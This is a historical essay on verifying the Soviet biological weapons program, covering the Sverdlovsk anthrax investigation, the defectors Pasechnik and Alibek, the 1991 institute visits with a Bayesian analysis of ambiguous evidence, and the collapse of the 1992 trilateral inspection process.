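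Meselson went to Moscow in 1986 to question Soviet doctors, and in April 1988 he brought some of them to the United States to present their case. They showed autopsy data and described 96 patients. Of these, 79 had intestinal anthrax, and 64 of them died. The other 17 had the skin form and survived. Meselson called the doctors' explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about the disease, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

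In a secret memorandum, *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, the senior intelligence officer Einsel (1988) conceded that the Soviet story of infected meat was plausible but observed that two thirds of the patients were men, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. A family that shares infected meat would be expected to fall ill together, so the pattern looked more like the result of an accident near people's workplaces. Einsel also calculated that the entire Soviet Union normally had about 17 intestinal cases a year. The Soviets explained the high share of men by saying that the head of a household got the largest portion of meat and that drinking had damaged many men's stomachs.

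Einsel had the better argument, based partly on numbers that the Soviet doctors had given in public. But Meselson's position was more defensible than it looks now. He could examine the Soviet account, while the American one rested on secret and secondhand reports, and he kept asking for permission to investigate in Sverdlovsk itself. He nevertheless gave too much weight to a case that came entirely from the accused government. State Department officials had complained in 1986 that he did not ask the Soviets tough questions.

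### Mapping the victims against the wind

Meselson's team got permission to visit Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, had been the region's Communist Party chief during the 1979 outbreak. In May 1992, he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted that a military development caused it, but he gave no details. The team went to the city that June and returned in August 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes their investigation.

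The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to reconstruct the list of victims. The Russian government had listed 68 dead to compensate their families. The team compared this list with gravestones, surviving hospital lists, and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, for a total of 66 deaths. They also found 11 survivors.

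Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, and with survivors or their families, to learn where each patient had been in the days before falling ill. The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, including some who survived, and marked each person's probable daytime location on a map. Fifty-seven of these locations fell within a narrow strip about four kilometers long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more patients worked elsewhere but lived inside the strip.

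The date of exposure comes from five patients who lived and worked outside the affected strip of the city. They were army reservists who had attended classes at a base inside it, and a diary showed that the classes began on Monday, April 2. They went home every evening, so they must have been exposed during the day that week. Farther out, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers from the compound. The earliest animal deaths with a documented diagnosis were on April 5.

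The team obtained wind records from the city's airport. Between the reservists' arrival and the first recorded human illness on April 4, the wind had blown along the line of cases only on Monday, April 2, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2 percent of the readings showed wind from that direction. Contaminated meat was very unlikely to have produced such a straight line of cases. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax spores had escaped into the air from the military facility on April 2 and that the wind had carried them over the victims.

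A single date of exposure also explained why the epidemic lasted so long. If everyone inhaled the spores on April 2, the slowest fatal case took 43 days to develop. Experiments on monkeys had already shown that spores could survive in the lungs for weeks, but both sides had overlooked this. The Americans had not needed to assume a second group of victims, and Meselson had been right to doubt that there was one.

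Russian officers continued to deny the accident. In 1998, General Valentin Yevstigneyev of the defense ministry argued that nobody on the base had fallen ill, while people 50 kilometers away had. But the compensation list includes five residents of Compound 19, and residents of the village 50 kilometers away told the researchers that only animals there had caught the disease.

### What the outbreak could not settle

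The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* quotes Meselson as calling the study "definitive proof". It proved where the spores came from but not what they were for. His team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram had escaped, depending mostly on how much people vary in susceptibility. A laboratory doing lawful defensive research could hold that much, and the researchers ended their paper by saying that the work at the compound remained unknown.

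American weapons specialists thought Meselson's estimate of the amount released was absurdly low. William Patrick, a veteran of the American germ weapons program, recalled that he and other experts "hooted" when Meselson presented his figures. An Army summary of 1981 had put the release at tens of kilograms, and the DIA's booklet gave a maximum of ten kilograms. Smithson puts it at about 100 grams. The dispute matters because in 1980 the American agencies had inferred an unlawful stock from the number of victims. If Meselson's figure is right, a trace could have killed that many people, and the agencies' argument did not support their conclusion, although the conclusion was true.

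The field study also contradicted other parts of the DIA's 1986 account. The DIA described a probable explosion, hundreds of deaths and perhaps 1,000 or more cases, and said that soldiers took total control and sprayed roofs from aircraft. The field study found far fewer victims. It also found that fire brigades had washed the buildings and that the military had taken little part in the public health response. Yet Wampler and Blanton judge that the Reagan administration's charges, taken together, understated the Soviet program.

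Former insiders later said that a missing exhaust filter caused the accident and that the compound was an anthrax production plant. Alibek is the best-known source for this, but he was not there. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* notes that he relied on what colleagues told him and that he dates the accident to March 30. The wind and the reservists' diary make April 2 much more likely. Even for the most closely studied event in the program's history, outsiders could establish the place and the day themselves but needed insiders to tell them the compound's purpose.

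### What Pasechnik told the British

When Pasechnik defected in October 1989, he was director of Biopreparat's Leningrad institute, so he knew that the work was offensive, how his institute fitted into the organization, and where some of the other work took place. The British and American governments could not have learned this from photographs or journal articles. His account disproved the assumption that a nuclear power would do without germ weapons, and it gave both governments particular institutes to ask about. Between 1991 and 1994, British and American experts visited seven sites, including his institute, partly to test what he had said.

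Some of what he described went beyond his own laboratories. He said that Soviet doctrine might include secretly releasing germs in cities so that Moscow could deny responsibility. In a 1993 BBC interview, which Chas Bartolome quotes, he said that preparing to attack a city of 100,000 could take about a week and that the attack would kill about half the population. A scientist in his position might well have known such things, but his listeners could not check them.

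According to CISSM, his debriefing lasted several months, and the CIA summarized it. American officials later gave Soviet leaders several versions of the summary. In May 1990, the two Western governments privately confronted Moscow. The Military-Industrial Commission and Biopreparat wrote a denial, which Alibek carried to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov replied that he knew who Alibek was and that "none of what is written here is true".

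That same month Lev Zaikov, the party secretary responsible for the defense industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a three-page memorandum describing the program, though it included some false information and the claim that the Americans were doing the same. Historians now have this memorandum to support Pasechnik's account. At the time, Western leaders had only the replies of Gorbachev, who first said he would find out and then said there was no such program.

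### Why some debriefers did not believe Alibek

Alibek left for the United States in the fall of 1992, after Yeltsin had admitted the Soviet violation, so he could add more about the program's extent than about its existence. As a senior manager, he could describe many institutes, the factories held in reserve for war, the genetic engineering and the intended uses of the weapons.

According to Alibek's memoir, his first debriefers were more interested in counting things than in the new agents he was trying to describe. A leading scientist from the U.S. Army's infectious disease institute dismissed his account of drug-resistant and more virulent pathogens as "sheer fantasy". The skeptics reasoned that natural germs such as Ebola were already deadly enough, so no army would spend years improving them. American officials began to accept his claims only when a veteran of their own former weapons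 program joined the sessions. His account naturally favors him, but the reasoning he attributes to the debriefers resembles that of the analysts who had looked for an American-style proving ground in the Aral Sea.

Scientists at Obolensk, another Biopreparat institute, later supported part of his account by openly publishing work in 1997 on a modified anthrax strain that resisted antibiotics and a vaccine. The director of the Vector institute admitted combining genes from other viruses with vaccinia, the relatively mild virus used in smallpox vaccine, but did not admit doing so with smallpox itself. The vaccinia work is consistent with vaccine research as well as weapons research, so his admission leaves the claim about smallpox unresolved.

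The debriefers' caution was sometimes justified, since Alibek made doubtful claims about the SS-18 missile and production quantities. But their questions could also be too narrow. Serguei Popov, a scientist who had worked on some of the most advanced agents, said intelligence officials first debriefed him eight years after he reached the United States. Even then, they asked mainly whether four former institutes might leak materials or expertise to other countries, and hardly asked about what he had made.

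### One senior defector in about fifteen years

The BWC had been in force for fourteen and a half years when Pasechnik defected, and in that time no one else of his rank had left a program that employed tens of thousands of people. People with less access did talk. Wampler and Blanton summarize an unsigned memorandum of September 1992 in the State Department's files that draws on years of conversations with former Soviet citizens who had been involved in the program. Another scientist from Pasechnik's institute defected in 1992, and CISSM links this to the pressure that brought Russia to talks that September. But governments cannot plan on defections, and the absence of defectors before 1989 was not evidence that the Soviet Union was complying.

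Investigators can check an insider's account against other witnesses, documents or the sites. In 1989, Britain had no second senior witness to compare with Pasechnik and no access to the Soviet archives. Alibek later provided a comparison, but he too came from Biopreparat, so both men could have heard the same rumors about the military side and lacked the same facts. Even a convincing defector's account needs such checks, as American analysts learned after relying in 2002 on a single Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, for their claim that Iraq had mobile germ factories. Pasechnik's account was much better than Curveball's, but British and American officials could not be sure of it until their own experts had seen some of the institutes.

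## What did inspectors find in January 1991?

In January 1991, fifteen British and American visitors spent two weeks touring four Biopreparat institutes. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) describes them as the first team to inspect another country for biological weapons and says they had little experience of verifying arms agreements. They saw equipment that matched what Pasechnik had described after his defection, and few of them believed the explanations they were given.

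### How the visits came about

The Soviet government offered the visits while denying that it had anything to hide. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) contains eight internal documents from the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a member of the Central Committee's staff. In early January 1990, the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation and exchanging some information about biological weapons. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict all earlier Soviet claims never to have had such weapons. The next day, Deputy Foreign Minister Viktor Karpov withdrew the proposal, blaming "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

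The American and British ambassadors delivered their joint protest on May 14, 1990. Three days later, the American secretary of state, James Baker, raised it with Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze during a drive to Zagorsk. Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true but would check. In late July, officials met twice in Lev Zaikov's office to write Shevardnadze's answer. In the resulting talking points, titled *Biological weapons*, Shevardnadze was to tell Baker "We have no biological weapons," then offer visits to any biological facility named in the American memorandum and invite American scientists to work there.

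About five months passed between this offer and the first visit. The two sides had to agree on the number of sites and their boundaries, the length of each visit, the size of the team, vaccinations, and what the visitors could enter and record. The Soviet side also began to ask for return visits. Kelly regrets the delay because it gave the Soviet authorities time to clean the institutes and prepare cover stories.

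Accounts differ on who chose the four institutes. Kelly writes that Pasechnik knew them well and that the British and Americans had recent, detailed information about them. In their memoir, Alibek and Handelman write that the Foreign Ministry left the choice to Biopreparat, whose managers looked for places they could sacrifice. Both accounts may be right if the managers chose from institutes the Americans had already named. Alibek wanted to keep foreigners away from Stepnogorsk and Omutninsk because he thought the large industrial fermenters there would reveal the program. The general who ran the army's 15th Directorate ruled out every military site.

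### What did Gorbachev know?

Hoffman's documents show that Shevardnadze, Yazov and Zaikov were among the officials who discussed the concealment. There is less evidence about Mikhail Gorbachev. Zaikov wrote his memorandum of May 15, 1990, at Gorbachev's request, so Gorbachev had at least a slanted outline of the program when he discussed it privately with President George H. W. Bush at Camp David on June 2. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's earlier role unclear.

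Alibek puts Gorbachev's involvement earlier. He says that in the spring of 1990 he drafted a four-paragraph decree for Gorbachev to sign that would end Biopreparat's offensive work. Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, sent the draft to the Kremlin and showed Alibek the approved version on May 5. Someone had added a paragraph that required Biopreparat to "keep all of its facilities prepared for further manufacture and development". When Alibek protested, Kalinin replied that everyone could now do as they wanted.

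Alibek says he used the first paragraph to order the destruction of a test chamber at Stepnogorsk, while a colleague authorized new railcars for mobile production plants. By his account, the Vector institute at Koltsovo converted some of its largest buildings to civilian work by the end of 1990 but went ahead with a new building for growing dangerous viruses. Visitors to such an institute could have seen a real conversion and still misjudged where the institute was heading.

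The decree is not among the eight documents that Hoffman published. Even if Alibek remembers it correctly, he did not know who had added the paragraph, and he had dealt with Gorbachev's office only through Kalinin. Smithson, relying partly on Alibek's memoir, goes further. She writes that the Politburo approved a plan to show only scrubbed sites, and that Gorbachev stipulated in a separate document that weapons development and production should resume after the visits. The claim that Gorbachev ordered production to resume is much stronger than the claim that plants were to be kept ready, and it needs better evidence than Alibek's recollection.

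The Spectator (1993) found it hard to believe that Gorbachev had not demanded explanations after repeated Western complaints. That is a fair inference, but he may have received false ones. *The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) concludes that he tried to end the program, though the American and British governments never got clear evidence that he succeeded. The safest reading is that Gorbachev knew by the time of the visits that his government was hiding something serious. It is still unclear how much he understood and whether he wanted the program to continue.

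### How the hosts prepared

Alibek escorted the visitors, and his memoir is the fullest account from the Soviet side. Some of his dates cannot be right. He writes that the tour began on a Monday in mid-January, with two days for each institute, but he places the farewell banquet one day after the Gulf War's air campaign began, which was that same week. He also reconstructed the dialogue. But Christopher Davis, the defense intelligence officer who led the British group, independently describes several of the same incidents in *Dr. Christopher Davis*, an interview with the American public television program Frontline.

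The hosts' main tactic was to use up time. On the first morning, the bus driver went so slowly that Alibek thought they were lost. Institute directors gave long speeches and served large meals, with vodka and cognac to dull their guests' curiosity. KGB officers joined the welcoming party. The hosts banned video and insisted on taking any photographs themselves. Alibek also objected to a small tape recorder but gave way.

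Staff hid whatever incriminating evidence they could move and memorized explanations for the rest. The weekend before the tour, Alibek had Obolensk and Koltsovo completely disinfected, and he admits that people could safely have walked through any of the laboratories without protective clothing. Directors at both institutes still warned the visitors that anyone who entered certain laboratories might have to stay in quarantine, which at Obolensk meant a couple of weeks. Anyone quarantined would have missed the rest of the tour.

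### Chekhov and Obolensk

The team started at the Institute of Immunology near Chekhov, south of Moscow. Kelly counts it among the institutes that did weapons research but reports no findings from the visit. Alibek says its work was largely theoretical or defensive and it held no suspicious pathogens. Davis remembered a guard room with guns on the wall, which struck him as odd for a civilian institute. This was weak evidence, since any laboratory with dangerous cultures might want armed guards. The director talked for most of the first morning, leaving only a few hours after lunch for the inspection. The hosts stalled even where they believed they had little to conceal, so the visitors could not tell from the stalling alone where the secrets were.

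The team next visited Obolensk, a huge institute for research on bacteria, and asked to see its plague laboratories and its dynamic aerosol chambers, in which the air moves. Officials refused access to both, citing quarantine rules, so the team could not check the claims about Obolensk's plague work, which were among the most important against it. Kelly calls the quarantine excuse spurious, and Alibek's admission about the disinfection supports him.

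Davis then pointed on a map to a building with an explosive chamber, a blast-proof steel room. Researchers use such rooms to test how germs behave when an explosion scatters them. By Davis's account, the chamber was dark, and his hosts said the bulb had burned out or the switch was broken. When a colleague handed him a flashlight, one of the hosts grabbed Davis's hand, apparently thinking the flashlight was a secret sampling device. The host let go only after several minutes and an appeal to the visitors' diplomatic status.

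With the light on, Davis saw heavy dents on the inside of the steel door. He asked how they had got there if nobody had set off explosives. The hosts answered that the door had fitted badly and workmen had used hammers on it. Alibek heard about the quarrel from the Soviet guide, a scientist named Petukhov. His account agrees with Davis's on the darkness, the struggle and the hammers, but it includes a lost key and puts the dents in the walls rather than the door.

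Petukhov had forgotten the prepared answer. According to Alibek, the staff were supposed to admit to the explosions and say that the institute was studying how to protect soldiers from an enemy's germ bombs. That would have explained the dents and the chamber without admitting a breach. Davis could reject the hammer story by looking at the door, but he would have needed the experimental records or a candid staff member to disprove the prepared one. Over dinner that evening, he told Alibek that the visitors did not believe anything they were hearing.

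### Koltsovo and Leningrad

Bad weather forced the team's charter plane to Siberia to stop overnight in Sverdlovsk, and some of the visitors suspected another trick. Alibek recalls that the visitors were astonished to see steel fermenters at the Vector institute in Koltsovo that were larger than any Western company would use to make vaccines. The fermenters' size was directly relevant to the general purpose criterion, but the team had no reliable production figures to compare it with. Alibek also says the hosts kept the visitors on the ground floor of a main research building, below the floors where staff worked on smallpox and Ebola.

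The most serious dispute was about smallpox. After doctors eradicated the disease, the World Health Organization allowed only two laboratories to keep the live virus, one of them in Moscow. Keeping it at Koltsovo would therefore have broken an international arrangement, whatever the scientists were doing with it. That made live smallpox much simpler to ask about than a fermenter, which also has legitimate uses.

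Kelly reports that technical staff admitted researching smallpox and that senior officials then contradicted them. Davis told Frontline that his hosts began talking about cloning the DNA of a smallpox variant. When he asked whether they had any smallpox, they said no. The hosts then stopped the tour and kept his group in a room for an hour or more while telephone calls went around the institute. The technicians may not have known which parts of their work they were supposed to hide, since most people in the program were told so little.

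The contradiction did not show whether Koltsovo had live smallpox virus, because a laboratory can clone pieces of smallpox DNA without it. The team also learned that researchers had used an aerosol chamber, one that could release material by explosion, for work on an orthopoxvirus. That group includes both smallpox and vaccinia, so the team could not tell from the name which virus it was. Even live smallpox might have been used for vaccine research. But the officials could not properly account for the smallpox or the aerosol work, as a lawful program should have been able to do.

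A laboratory test might have shown whether smallpox was there. The inspectors asked to take air samples and smears, but Alibek replied that he had no instructions allowing them to take samples abroad. He said he could request permission but they would have to wait for an answer, and they did not press him. He and Vector's director had feared for months that the team would bring equipment that could detect viral DNA, which Alibek thought would have found irrefutable evidence of smallpox.

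Davis also saw a system at Koltsovo for modeling how airborne particles move over towns and countryside. His hosts said they used it to track pollution from chimneys. He believed its original purpose was to predict the spread of a germ attack, but conceded it could also track pollution.

Alibek expected no trouble at the last stop, Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, because its staff had already removed the evidence. He had forgotten a milling machine that was too heavy to move. When a visitor asked what it was for, the deputy director said it ground salt. But the mill was sealed to keep powder away from its operators, which is unnecessary for grinding ordinary salt. The hosts said the institute's dynamic and explosive chambers were for agricultural projects, and Kelly writes that they also misrepresented studies on plague, especially on producing it. The visitors could compare these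 answers with what Pasechnik had said.

### Why there was no "smoking gun"

Kelly judges that the visits confirmed American and British intelligence on Soviet violations but "did not provide the proverbial 'smoking gun'". A filled bomb, an order for weapon agent or honest production records might have provided that proof. The team had no access to the military sites where bombs were most likely to be and could not work with documents at the institutes. It also had too little time to pursue the most important questions.

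What the inspectors saw could in principle have belonged to a defensive program. They were confident that the institutes were doing something else because of how their hosts behaved and what they had learned before arriving. Kelly acknowledges that the teams used intelligence as the baseline for judging activities and explanations because they lacked a full Soviet account.

This reliance carried a risk of circular reasoning. If a visitor believes that a chamber is for weapons because Pasechnik said so, the chamber cannot count as strong proof that Pasechnik was right. The visits did test claims of his that could have been wrong, such as what equipment an institute had, and confirmed them. But the people who wrote the team's reports already knew of the Soviet violations, and both governments still kept those reports secret when Kelly published his chapter in 2002. Outsiders have had to rely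 on what a few participants later chose to tell them.

According to The Guardian's (2001) obituary of Pasechnik, the defector's information also enabled the British prime minister, John Major, to confront Gorbachev in Moscow in 1991, reportedly with the words "We've got the goods on you!"

### A worked example of ambiguous evidence

A calculation with hypothetical numbers can show why the same chamber satisfied an informed visitor but would not have persuaded a skeptic. Suppose a visitor thinks an institute is equally likely to be a weapons institute or an honest defense institute. Suppose 90% of weapons institutes and 60% of honest defense institutes have a test chamber. Among 100 institutes of each kind, 150 have a chamber, and 90 of those are weapons institutes. Finding a chamber should therefore raise the visitor's belief in a weapons program from 50% to 60%.

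Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after the finding = odds before × (chance of the finding if guilty ÷ chance of the finding if innocent)

The visitor starts at even odds, or 1 to 1. Finding the chamber multiplies those odds by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, giving odds of 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%. If the visitor instead found something 20 times more likely to be found at a weapons institute, such as a bomb-filling line with traces of plague, the odds would become 20 to 1, or about 95%.

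The conclusion also depends on what a person believed beforehand, so two people could reason correctly from the same finding and still disagree. Someone who had read Pasechnik's debriefing and was already 95% sure would move to about 97% after seeing the chamber, while a skeptic who started at 20% would reach only 27%.

Several pieces of weak evidence could in principle add up to strong evidence. If a chamber, a sealed mill, a stock of plague and a high-containment laboratory each multiplied the odds by 1.5, the four together would multiply them by about 5, raising the visitor's confidence from 50% to roughly 84%. Eight such findings would raise it to 96%, about as high as the single strong finding would.

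That multiplication is valid only if the findings are independent within each kind of institute. Among honest institutes, for example, those with a chamber must be no more likely than the others to have a mill or a stock of plague. In practice, these items tend to occur together, because they all have the same innocent explanation, which is research on defenses against airborne plague. As an extreme case, suppose 60% of honest institutes do such research and have all four items, while the other 40% have none. Among weapons institutes, 90% have all four and the rest have none. The first item the visitor finds raises the probability that the institute is a weapons institute to 60%. The other three don't change it, because any institute with one item has all four.

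Real institutes would fall somewhere between these two cases. A second or third finding adds evidence of a weapons program if it is less likely under the innocent explanation than under the guilty one. Inspectors should therefore look for things the cover story explains poorly, such as fermenters far too large for the stated research, rather than for more of the equipment it already explains.

This is also why the hosts' improvised answers hurt them. Their prepared cover story, that the work was defensive, could explain the chambers, the plague and perhaps the mill. Instead, they blamed the dents on hammers and said that the mill was for salt and the chambers for farming, which replaced one plausible story with several implausible ones that all had to be true. If half of weapons institutes would give such answers and only a tenth of honest ones would, hearing them would multiply the odds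 that this was a weapons institute by 5, raising a visitor's estimate from 60% to about 88%.

The real factor was probably smaller, because a Soviet institute doing only lawful defense work would also have had military secrets and KGB supervision. Davis thought some of his hosts were afraid of being personally implicated under international law, and frightened people may lie about lawful work. Staff who answer to the same security service may also tell similar lies at every site, so a visitor cannot simply multiply together the factors for each lie.

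## Why did the three-power inspection agreement of 1992 fail?

In December 1991, eleven months after British and American experts toured Biopreparat's institutes, a Soviet team inspected four sites in the United States. The Soviet government had begun asking for return visits before the January tour. It chose the American sites and asked to see nothing in Britain. Three of the sites had contributed to the American weapons program at various times between 1946 and 1969: a test facility at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and a toxicology center at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. The fourth, a branch of the Salk Institute in Pennsylvania, supplied vaccines to the military under a government contract.

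The Soviet team saw plenty of old equipment in the United States. According to Kelly, Pine Bluff had dilapidated storage bunkers, fermenters for producing agents and derelict lines for filling weapons. Fort Detrick could still produce agents on a pilot scale and had partly dismantled aerosol chambers, and the test grids at Dugway worked. The team claimed that the United States had a mothballed weapons capability.

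Kelly dismisses this charge as an obvious attempt to match Western concerns about the active Soviet program, and he was probably right about the motive. Alibek, who took part in the visit, later confirmed that the Soviet side had been deceptive throughout the exchange. But the charge was not absurd, because the Soviet Union itself relied on plants that stood ready for war, and the BWC had never required the United States to prove that its own capability was gone. Decay was the best evidence against the charge, since nobody could quickly fill weapons on a derelict line, but the grids at Dugway still worked. Kelly says they served defensive work around the time of the 1990–91 Gulf War. That may well be true, but the staff at Obolensk were supposed to give much the same explanation for their explosive chamber.

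### What Russia admitted and promised

The Soviet Union dissolved that same month, and Russia inherited both its treaty obligations and its weapons program. On April 11, 1992, President Yeltsin issued a decree outlawing any biological program that violated the BWC. The US State Department (2025) dates his announcement that a Soviet program had existed to the same day. Russia then filed its declaration under the BWC's confidence-building measures, including Form F, which covers past offensive and defensive programs. The form requires an account only of research and development since 1946, which Kelly considers too little information to judge a program's size or achievements.

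After a new defector gave information about Pasechnik's old institute in St. Petersburg that summer, Britain and the United States protested again. Senior British, American and Russian officials met in Moscow on September 10 and 11 and agreed on a joint statement, reprinted in full in the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). The visits and talks that followed are known as the trilateral process.

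In the statement, Russia said it had ended offensive research, dismantled experimental production lines and closed its test site. It also said it had dissolved the defense ministry department in charge of the program, cut the staff of its military biological programs by 50 percent and reduced their research funding by 30 percent. Outsiders could not check the percentages because Russia had never disclosed the original staff numbers or funding.

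Russia agreed to visits to any non-military biological site "at any time", with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews, and audio and video recording. Soviet hosts had refused or restricted most of these in January 1991. For military sites, the three governments used almost the same words but agreed only that working groups would discuss such visits, which would have to be reciprocal. Both kinds of visit were subject to "agreed principles" for protecting confidential information, but the governments had not yet agreed on any.

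Kelly counts six working groups, although the statement lists nine topics. Besides visits, the groups were to discuss joint work on biological defense, investment in converting weapons plants, a confidential exchange about past programs, public reporting and long-term exchanges of scientists. The governments carried out only the visits to non-military sites, mainly because the negotiators soon became absorbed in procedures for visiting military ones. The neglected topics included those that offered Russia the most, such as money for conversion and technical cooperation. Without them, the process consisted almost entirely of foreigners looking for evidence against Russia.

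### An inquiry and four visits

The first event under the statement was a Russian inquiry, ordered by Yeltsin, into Pasechnik's old institute. A commission of senior Russian academics met there from November 18 to 21, 1992, with American and British observers. Kelly writes that the observers asked the questions while the commission watched, and that officials from Biopreparat and two ministries also stayed passive. The commission concluded that the institute was currently doing nothing improper, which left open what it had done before. The observers thought the inquiry was superficial and were frustrated by the nature of the work still going on.

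The governments did not agree on how to protect proprietary information until May 12, 1993. Their agreement required hosts to brief visitors on the site's current research and products and to provide staff authorized to discuss its past. It also limited recording and sampling and introduced managed access, which lets a host shield some rooms, records or samples to protect legitimate secrets. Russia had promised unrestricted visits the previous September, but it obtained these restrictions before the first visit took place.

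Visitors were to give 24 hours' notice, but they sometimes gave more, usually by announcing a Monday visit on the Friday before. They also had to give the host a formal statement of the features they thought violated the treaty, once with the notice and again on arrival. This was fair to hosts who had a good answer, but dishonest hosts could use the statement to prepare. Kelly says the Russian facilities were clearly ready for their visitors.

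In October 1993, a British and American team visited the institute of veterinary virology at Pokrov and the chemical plant at Berdsk. In January 1994, immediately before a summit between Yeltsin and President Clinton, a team went to the plant at Omutninsk and returned to Obolensk. The team looked mainly for signs that Russia had dismantled equipment or put buildings to new uses.

The teams were entitled to visit only four sites, and at three of them the two sides disagreed about where the site ended. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organizations that also worried the visitors. Defining a site by geography, or by what the buildings did together, would have included those neighbors. But a legal definition prevailed, so the visitors could inspect only the organization named in the request. The Russians offered access to the neighbors if the visitors gave up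 other sites. At Pokrov, they denied that the institute had any connection with an associated research institute.

If an inspection site is defined by legal ownership, the accused government can control how much an inspector sees by deciding who owns which building. This rule most helps a weapons program that spreads its work across several organizations, as the Soviet one did.

Even so, the teams saw things at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk that a pharmaceutical cover story explained poorly. These included large-scale production in buildings hardened against attack, space for weapons-filling lines, aerosol chambers, and stricter containment than the current work needed. This was good evidence of what the plants had been built for after 1975 but weaker evidence of how they were being used in 1993, since a plant that had really switched to medicines would have kept the same buildings.

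The teams reported only to Washington and London, and the three governments made no assessment on the spot. Russia therefore received no written findings to correct or rebut, and the process left no record that all three governments accepted.

### The return visits

In February 1994, Russian teams visited two sites of the drug company Pfizer and the Department of Agriculture's animal disease center on Plum Island, New York. The first Pfizer site, at Vigo, Indiana, had been a wartime plant for growing anthrax in large fermenters and filling weapons. Its equipment clearly dated from the 1940s and had long been falling apart, but nobody had paid to demolish it. The second, at Groton, Connecticut, was a working site. The Russians gave 48 hours' notice for each.

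Pfizer feared for its trade secrets and admitted the Russians only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Kelly doubts that the visits endangered the company's business, but they alarmed the American drug industry, whose opposition later contributed to the US rejection of a verification protocol for the BWC.

The March visit to Evans Medical in Liverpool went much better. The Russians suspected the company of making anthrax. It had packaged anthrax vaccine, made elsewhere, for British troops in the Gulf War, but had since stopped. Advisers from the British foreign and defense ministries helped the company handle access requests, and in Kelly's judgment the company showed that it had never done prohibited work. His account is the British one, and the Russian team may have reported differently. Still, the accusation was narrow, and Evans could offer a specific explanation that visitors could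 check against the plant.

### How the talks ended

In London in April 1994, the three governments discussed "Rules of the Road" for future visits, covering how to choose sites and what visitors could do there. The rules limited each visit to two days, excluded parts of a location outside the definition of the site, and required both sides to agree on a visit's objectives. A host could therefore object to the question that had prompted the visit. At the meeting, the Americans and British also presented confidential accounts of their former weapons programs, but Russia did not offer one in return.

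Russia gave a presentation on its offensive program in Moscow that October, but it fell far short of what the other two governments expected. In November, the defense minister Nicholas Soames told the British Parliament that the discussions were still under way "with the intention of establishing confidence in Russian compliance" (Hansard, 1994).

When senior diplomats met again in October 1995, they added weapons sites from before 1975 to a growing list of disputes. The governments also could not agree on visits to relevant sites in other countries, including former Soviet republics such as Kazakhstan, where the Stepnogorsk anthrax plant was located. The last step came in April 1996, when the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, who never answered.

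### Reciprocity and the alarm of the drug companies

Kelly thinks British and American confidence in the process began to erode when Moscow insisted on reciprocal visits, which Gorbachev's original invitation had not required. The two Western governments wanted something close to a challenge inspection, in which a state inspects another because of a specific suspicion and has no duty to open its own sites. The return visits drew attention away from Russia and gave it opportunities to make counter-accusations.

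But Kelly concedes that reciprocity also kept the process going. It helped Soviet officials persuade the directors of secret institutes to let foreigners in. He suggests that tougher negotiation against unfounded allegations might have avoided reciprocity, but that seems optimistic because the United States and Britain had no inspection rights under the BWC and depended on Russian consent.

The bigger difficulty was that the three countries had very different numbers of suspicious sites. The statement provided for rounds of four visits but did not specify whether Russia would match each of the other countries separately or both together. In 1994 the Russians visited three sites in the United States and one in Britain, matching the four sites visited in Russia. At four per round, visiting the 40 to 50 facilities in Smithson's estimate would have taken ten to thirteen rounds, and the Americans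 and British would have had to open as many sites of their own in return. They did not have that many plausibly suspicious sites, so more and more of the visits would have been to ordinary companies and laboratories.

Commercial alarm could also damage the process in this way. A single round of visits had required the vice president's help, and every further Russian site would have raised the prospect of another dispute at home. Pfizer did not stop the visits, however, and no evidence shows that it ended the talks.

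### The military sites and the missing account

No foreign team entered a Russian military biological site under the agreement, so the visitors saw the defense ministry's contractors but not the ministry's own weapons work. Smithson writes that this work included developing Lassa fever as a weapon.

Access would not have been enough without a baseline declaration. Kelly points out that inspectors need definite things to look for, and that these are hard to specify when the host has not declared its past activities, both lawful and unlawful. If Russia had declared that a plant once held a certain number of fermenters for wartime production and that they were removed in 1992, visitors could have counted what was left, examined the foundations and asked staff about the date. Without such a declaration, they had to work from intelligence. By 1993 they had satellite images and Alibek's knowledge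 as well as Pasechnik's, but both men came from Biopreparat rather than the military institutes.

Kelly thinks a complete oral account would have been enough, and that the governments could have kept it confidential to avoid teaching anyone else how to make weapons. He does not explain why Russia refused to give one. One likely reason is that many of the people it would have incriminated were still in charge. Kelly notes that senior directors who had taken part in the illegal work kept their posts at Biopreparat's institutes. A full account would also have given inspectors more places to visit.

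### Why managed access did not work

Managed access is meant for a host that has legitimate secrets but wants to show that it is following the rules. A company might cover a control panel but let an inspector measure the tank next to it. Managed access works only if the host looks for another way to answer the inspector's question. Kelly concludes that it failed in Russia because it needs a high level of cooperation. When hosts poorly explained what they were willing to show, visitors naturally became suspicious of the rest.

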